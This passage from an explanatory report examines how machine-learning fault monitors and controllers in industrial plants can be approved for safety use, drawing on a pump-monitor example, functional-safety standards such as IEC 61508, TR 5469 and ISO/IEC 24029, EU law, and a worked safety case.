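The paper emphasises the comparison with the deep ensemble, whose unsafe share is about twice as high. The improvement over Straddle is smaller, with a third fewer unsafe approvals and 18 percent fewer simulations. DEPLOY-RL's unsafe share rises slightly when its coverage falls to 85 percent, although a method that abstains more often should make fewer mistakes. This difference is within the reported error of about 1 percentage point, so the ranking is better supported than the exact values.

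Abstaining can also be unsafe, because it hands control to a conventional controller. By the same measure, 11.2 percent of robust model predictive controllers and 22.3 percent of ordinary feedback (PID) controllers were unsafe. The fallback version works with tighter limits, which may make it safer, but a plant would have to test that separately.

The method is also sensitive to errors in the contract. When the real conditions differed from it by 10 percent, the unsafe share of approved controllers rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. At 30 percent, the share reached 19.4 percent, though regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2 percent. Jang and colleagues stress that the guarantees apply only to the simulator, and advise also running a controller in shadow mode, where it receives live readings and computes commands while another controller runs the plant. This would reveal clearly wrong commands,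 but not how the plant would behave if it followed them.

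## What safety standards and law require for each role

A controller in shadow mode does no harm because nobody acts on its output. Once people or machines act on it, the evidence a plant needs depends on what happens after a wrong answer. The maker of the pump monitor could sell the same formula as an adviser, an alarm, part of a controller or an automatic shutdown, and each use would bring different duties.

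### Four roles for one classifier

| Role | Harm from a missed decision | Harm from a false decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operator | The pump runs on until a routine inspection finds the fault | An unnecessary inspection | Error rates for each class on the plant's own pumps, and a trial of how operators use the advice |
| Automatic alarm | Nobody knows that the pump needs attention | Interrupted work, and operators who learn to ignore the alarm | Share of failures missed, false alarms per day, behaviour under sensor faults |
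| Control within fixed limits | The process drifts until it reaches a limit | Wasted energy, wear and poor product | Proof that the limits hold for any command, and closed-loop tests |
| Protective shutdown | Damage, fire or injury | Lost production, and danger if the process needs the pump | A full functional-safety process and a failure probability within the required SIL |

If the pump cools a reactor, a false shutdown can cause the overheating that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The certificate from a convex score guarantees only that small input changes won't suppress an alarm, so it suits a pump that can safely stop at any time. A cooling pump also needs a guarantee that small input changes won't trigger a false alarm.

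### Sharing the work with simpler equipment

A plant can reduce the evidence it needs for a classifier by giving part of the job to other equipment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers several such designs. The identical Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), recommends designing the system to tolerate failures rather than only improving the AI. The options include a conventional back-up, a supervisor that restricts the AI's actions, and several models whose outputs are combined by vote.

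Suppose a simple temperature switch also stops the pump, but misses 2 percent of bearing failures because those bearings stay cool. If the acceptable miss rate is 0.5 percent of all bearing failures, the classifier has to catch three quarters of the failures that the switch misses. Testing the classifier on eleven such failures would show this with 95 percent confidence if it detected them all. A classifier working alone would have to detect 598 bearing failures without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that it meets the 0.5 percent limit.

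The saving is smaller than it looks because the switch misses only one failure in 50, so a plant would need records of about 550 failures to find 11 cool ones, unless engineers can produce cool failures on a test rig. Test results for ordinary, hot failures cannot replace them, because a classifier that misses 5 percent of failures overall might miss all of the cool ones. The switch and the classifier together would then still miss 2 percent of failures.

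When a network controls a plant, a supervisor can check each command before it reaches the plant. In the tank example from the closed-loop proofs, it would block any command that takes the level outside the safe range of −1 to 1. But if the supervisor and the network share a level sensor that is stuck at 0.1, both act on the wrong level, and the tank still reaches its limit after 20 minutes. A separate float switch at −0.9 would stop the process after 18 minutes, whatever the network does. The plant's operator then has to prove that the switch works and that two minutes are enough to stop the flow.

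Limits can also be too tight. TR 5469 points out that a network confined too closely ends up behaving like its limiter, so the plant gains nothing from it. If a system reacts slowly, the supervisor must also intervene while the system can still reach a safe state, because limiting only the command may come too late.

Voting between models helps only if they make different mistakes. Three networks trained on the same records will probably all miss a failure that isn't in those records. TR 5469 therefore suggests varying the development teams, the training data, the labelling rules and the sensors.

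### Input monitors and abstention

An input monitor checks whether sensor readings are reliable enough for the classifier to use. For the pump, it could flag a vibration signal that stays exactly constant for ten minutes, which would catch the stuck sensor that no certificate covered. It would miss a replay of old readings, because those still vary. Checking each sensor's range separately is also weak because, according to TR 5469, simple boundaries are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when there are many inputs.

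Abstention instead deals with readings close to the boundary, whether accurate or slightly inaccurate. If each pump sensor can be off by up to 0.3 standardised units (1.5 °C or 0.15 mm/s), the score can be off by up to 7 × 0.3 = 2.1. Suppose the monitor reports "normal" only for scores of −2.1 or less and abstains between −2.1 and 0. Sensor errors within these limits then cannot make it report "normal" for a pump whose true score is positive.

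The plant must have a way to handle abstentions. If it refers them to an operator, 1 percent of readings fall in the abstention band, and the monitor takes one reading a minute, the operator gets about 14 requests a day. The plant could instead switch to a conventional controller, as in DEPLOY-RL, or stop the pump if stopping is safe.

Abstaining near the boundary does not protect against large input errors. If the vibration sensor is stuck at its average, the failing pump at (2, 3) appears at (2, 0) with a score of −4, well outside the abstention band. A network's own confidence is no better as a trigger for abstaining unless engineers calibrate it, because classifiers can be confidently wrong.

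### When operators rely on the advice

People may stop checking for themselves when a model advises them, so advice may not be the easiest role to approve, even though a person makes the decision. Suppose inspectors miss 10 percent of failing pumps and the monitor misses 5 percent. If the inspectors keep examining every pump and the two kinds of error are independent, only 0.5 percent of failing pumps get past both. If they examine only the pumps the monitor flags, the monitor misses 5 percent and the inspectors miss a tenth of the remaining 95 percent, for a total of 14.5 percent, compared with 10 percent without the monitor.

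Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this danger by requiring providers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning in the manual probably won't change what a busy crew does, but a plant can keep a fixed inspection schedule that includes pumps the monitor hasn't flagged. The plant then also learns how many failures the monitor misses, which it couldn't learn by inspecting only flagged pumps.

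### What IEC 61508 expects of software

Software fails because of mistakes people make when specifying, writing or changing it, so IEC 61508 controls how they develop it. Engineers write the safety requirements, derive a design from them, write the code, and test each stage against the one before. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and back. The standard recommends techniques for each step, with stricter recommendations at higher SILs.

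A trained model fits this process badly from the start, because developers often use machine learning when nobody can write a complete specification. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, where the requirement would have to cover every case, including a person in a wheelchair. Some standards for person detection avoid this problem by specifying the measurement, such as how many pixels must return a value within a tolerance. Such a requirement can be tested whatever software is used, but it is narrower than "detect every pedestrian".

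Tracing requirements to parts of a large network is just as hard, because no single weight fulfils a requirement such as triggering the alarm when a bearing is hot and shaking. Measures of test coverage also lose their meaning. The original pump monitor runs the same line of code for every reading, so a single test executes all of its code without showing where the decision boundary lies.

IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. The standard mentions AI once, as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. According to TR 5469, that entry is under review for future editions.

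These difficulties concern only the model. The compiler, the processor and the libraries that multiply the weights are ordinary technology, and engineers can assess them in the usual way.

### TR 5469 and the TS 22440 drafts

TR 5469 sorts applications along two axes, the technology and its use. A component belongs to Class I if existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it. It belongs to Class II if they are not enough but engineers can fill the gap with further methods, and to Class III if no known methods can fill it. A deep network usually falls into Class II or III.

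The usage levels describe how much depends on the AI:

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | Protective shutdown |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | Diagnosis of the shutdown's own sensors |
| B1, B2 | Only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that proposes alarm limits |
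| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Advice or control that changes how often the shutdown must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect | A maintenance forecast on a separate computer |

For Class II, every level from A1 to C needs a suitable set of additional requirements. For Class III, the report identifies no suitable set at any of these levels. At level D, existing standards are enough even for Class III. Only level D permits a model that keeps learning in operation. A monitor whose advice only adds to existing protection can count as level C if its failure is not critical. That condition no longer holds if the inspectors stop checking pumps that look healthy.

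An alarm is part of the safety system if the plant relies on it to prevent an accident. It belongs in level C if an independent shutdown prevents the accident and the alarm only gives operators a chance to act earlier.

A technical report provides information but sets no requirements, so a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing a technical specification, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional-safety standards lack comprehensive requirements for AI. According to the German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 contains requirements and Part 2 contains guidance. Part 3 provides examples. All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool.

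The specification is late. The committee's voting and comment period for Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In June, Reynolds & Moore, a safety consultancy with a voting member in the working group, held a webinar on the future direction of Part 1, and its mid-October course on all three parts still used a draft. A maker who wants to use a classifier in an industrial safety function therefore has to agree on the additional requirements with an assessor, using TR 5469 and the drafts as a guide.

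### Robustness standards without a required radius

The ISO/IEC 24029 series specifically covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), reviews the available methods for assessing robustness. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to use formal methods.

Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, a stability criterion must state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property that should hold. The proof that the neural pump monitor raises an alarm everywhere between 65 and 80 °C and between 2.5 and 4.0 mm/s has this form. A proof that covers only inputs near one recorded reading is also acceptable, but the standard notes that it does not extend to other samples. The standard also covers how far a numerical output may vary, which inputs matter most, and which states a controlled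 system can reach.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, though ISO lists voting on it as closed. The December 2025 text, ISO/IEC (2025), calls for developers to name the disturbances they expect, test them separately and in meaningful combinations, and repeat the tests in operation. They must set a threshold before the test and justify it for the task and setting. One method measures how far accuracy falls under disturbance, and the network passes if the drop is smaller than the threshold. A monitor that always reports "normal" would have no drop, so an assessor must also require good accuracy.

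The draft also describes the method behind CLEVER. In line with Goodfellow's objection, it states that developers should use the method only to compare models, not to assess a model in absolute terms. The draft places the same limit on a curvature measure.

Neither Part 2 nor the draft of Part 3 sets a required radius, and a universal one would make little sense because the radius a plant needs depends on its instruments and how it maintains them. The vibration sensor, for example, drifts by 0.01 standardised units a day, so the alarm has to withstand an error of 0.9 if technicians recalibrate the sensor every 90 days, or 3.65 if they do so once a year. At (2, 3) the alarm tolerates a vibration error of just under 2, so a plant that recalibrates yearly could meet the requirement by switching to every 90 days, without changing the classifier.

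### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machinery with such systems built in. A control system of this kind must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, allow people to correct it at all times, and record data on its safety-related decisions, but these requirements do not specify a perturbation set.

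The wording clearly covers a monitor that keeps learning after delivery. It is less clear whether it covers a classifier with frozen weights, which learned its behaviour but no longer changes. A maker who wants to treat a frozen model as outside the rule should settle this with the assessor early.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which a provider may achieve with back-up or fail-safe plans. The article also requires measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, where appropriate. It sets no numerical threshold, so providers have to justify the level they choose.

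The law firm Cooley reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The European Parliament says the delay gives time to prepare standards and support. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component.

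According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Act no longer applies directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead use that regulation to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI.

Which law applies to the pump monitor depends on where and how it is used. A maker who sells it as a safety component for machines must follow the Machinery Regulation and any requirements the Commission adds. If a water company uses it, Article 15 of the AI Act may apply from December 2027, because the Act classes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. A monitor that only helps to schedule maintenance may not be a safety component.

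### Security agencies and sector rules

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to check whether AI is the right tool, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure a process can continue safely if the AI fails. They also advise sending data out of the control network without opening a permanent way in. They are especially wary of language models and do not want them to make safety decisions.

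An outgoing-only connection from the pump would let a remote classifier advise the maintenance team, but a successful attack on the classifier couldn't stop the motor. The plant also couldn't use that classifier for automatic shutdown.

Road vehicles have more detailed rules than industrial plants. ISO (2024) published a specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, for use alongside two older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. The paper's case study is a model that estimates a battery's charge, which is more like an industrial monitor than a self-driving car is. The engineers first decide which parts ISO 26262 can still cover, then assign AI-specific safety requirements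 to the rest.

Those requirements need a defined input space, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Engineers derive the requirements from the function's purpose, the safety analysis and any weaknesses they discover in operation. A certificate's perturbation set could come from the same work, since engineers have to state which inputs the model must handle.

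Aviation's rules deal more closely with the learning process. EASA introduced "learning assurance" in 2020 and extended it in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Learning assurance sets objectives for the data, the training and the finished model. Developers verify the trained model, then verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because rounding and compression errors can invalidate a certificate. The objectives also cover the model's stability and robustness, and EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods for these. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this approach.

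Railway engineers are more cautious. A draft amendment to their software standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI without changing the core requirements. It focuses on software that isn't safety-critical and on tools that support development.

### A safety case for the pump

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of one main claim divided into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. The road-vehicle life cycle begins with a safety case, and TR 5469 also places the acceptance criteria for a model within one.

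Suppose the pump monitor stops the motor automatically, and the main claim is that the plant will have at most one undetected bearing failure in 2,000 years. The argument could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Role of a boundary certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings begin to fail at most once in 10 years | Maintenance records | None |
| Sensor errors stay within a stated set | Calibration records, checks for stuck sensors | None, but this set is the one to certify |
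| The monitor recognises failing pumps from accurate readings | Tests on recorded failures | None |
| Errors within the set do not silence the alarm | Certificates for the same recorded failures | Direct proof |
| The installed software makes the same decisions | Proven rounding limits, tests on the installed computer | The certificate must include the rounding limits |
| The motor stops when the alarm sounds | Regular trip tests | None |
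| Nobody changes the model or sensors without a review | Change records | A new model needs new certificates |

The certificate supports the fourth claim and can also make the test data for the third more useful. If the maker has accurate readings from 600 independent bearing failures that represent those the plant will meet, and the monitor detects all of them, the maker can state with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 0.5 percent of failures when the sensors are accurate. If all 600 readings also have certificates that cover the stated sensor errors, the same limit holds for any error within that set, and the maker doesn't have to test each combination of errors.

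If 12 of the 600 readings have no certificate, a cautious assessor counts them as misses, and the limit rises to 3.2 percent. Some of those alarms may withstand the errors, so a stronger verifier could lower the limit without changing the monitor. Even a limit of 0.5 percent would use up the plant's whole allowance and leave nothing for a motor switch that sticks. The maker would need more recorded failures, or the plant would need a second layer of protection.

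This argument fails if any of the other claims is false. If a sensor sticks, for example, the error falls outside the stated set and none of the 600 certificates apply. Listing the claims separately lets an assessor see that spending money on a sensor check may reduce the risk more than spending it on a larger radius.

### Proof, statistics or exclusion

People who favour formal proof want guarantees for inputs that nobody has tested. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2 supports this view, stating that statistics can demonstrate robustness but proving it requires formal analysis. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the proof to a small monitor built from formal specifications instead of to the network. The monitor keeps the output within a safe range regardless of what the network computes. This works well for control, where engineers can often specify the safe range. It is harder for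 fault detection, because a monitor that could recognise every failing pump would make the classifier unnecessary.

Those who prefer statistical evidence want to know how often the whole system fails in use. Tests can reveal that the pump monitor misses cracked impellers, which a proof about the boundary cannot do. According to TR 5469, such tests give a confidence interval for the error rate rather than a hard upper limit, and the interval depends on the test data resembling the data in use. TR 5469 also suggests including rare but dangerous events more often than they occur in use, so the results need weighting to correct for this.

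A third group would keep learned models out of safety functions. *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, a 2022 message to safety engineers from Ladkin, who also co-wrote the work on failure-free testing, cites research showing that the same training data can produce networks that behave differently. Freezing the weights removes that variation from the installed product but does not show that the maker froze a good version. exida, a functional-safety company, writes in the summary of a talk on TS 22440 that progress has taken longer than expected and that the crucial methods may still be undiscovered.

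The disagreement matters most for protective shutdown. All three groups could accept a classifier that advises the maintenance team while inspections continue, or one that controls a tank protected by an independent switch. For a shutdown with few inputs, engineers can also avoid the dispute by extracting what the model has learned and writing it as traditional software, a practice TR 5469 mentions. This doesn't work for a network with hundreds of inputs. But the original pump monitor is a single formula, so engineers could check 3a + 4b = 10 against what they know about bearings and adopt it as an ordinary alarm limit. They would still need evidence that it is the right limit, but they could specify, trace and review it under IEC 61508.

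In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and a participant in the standards work, writes that an engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took that risk. Kindermann expects that engineers may one day have to explain why they left out an AI system that would have prevented the accident.
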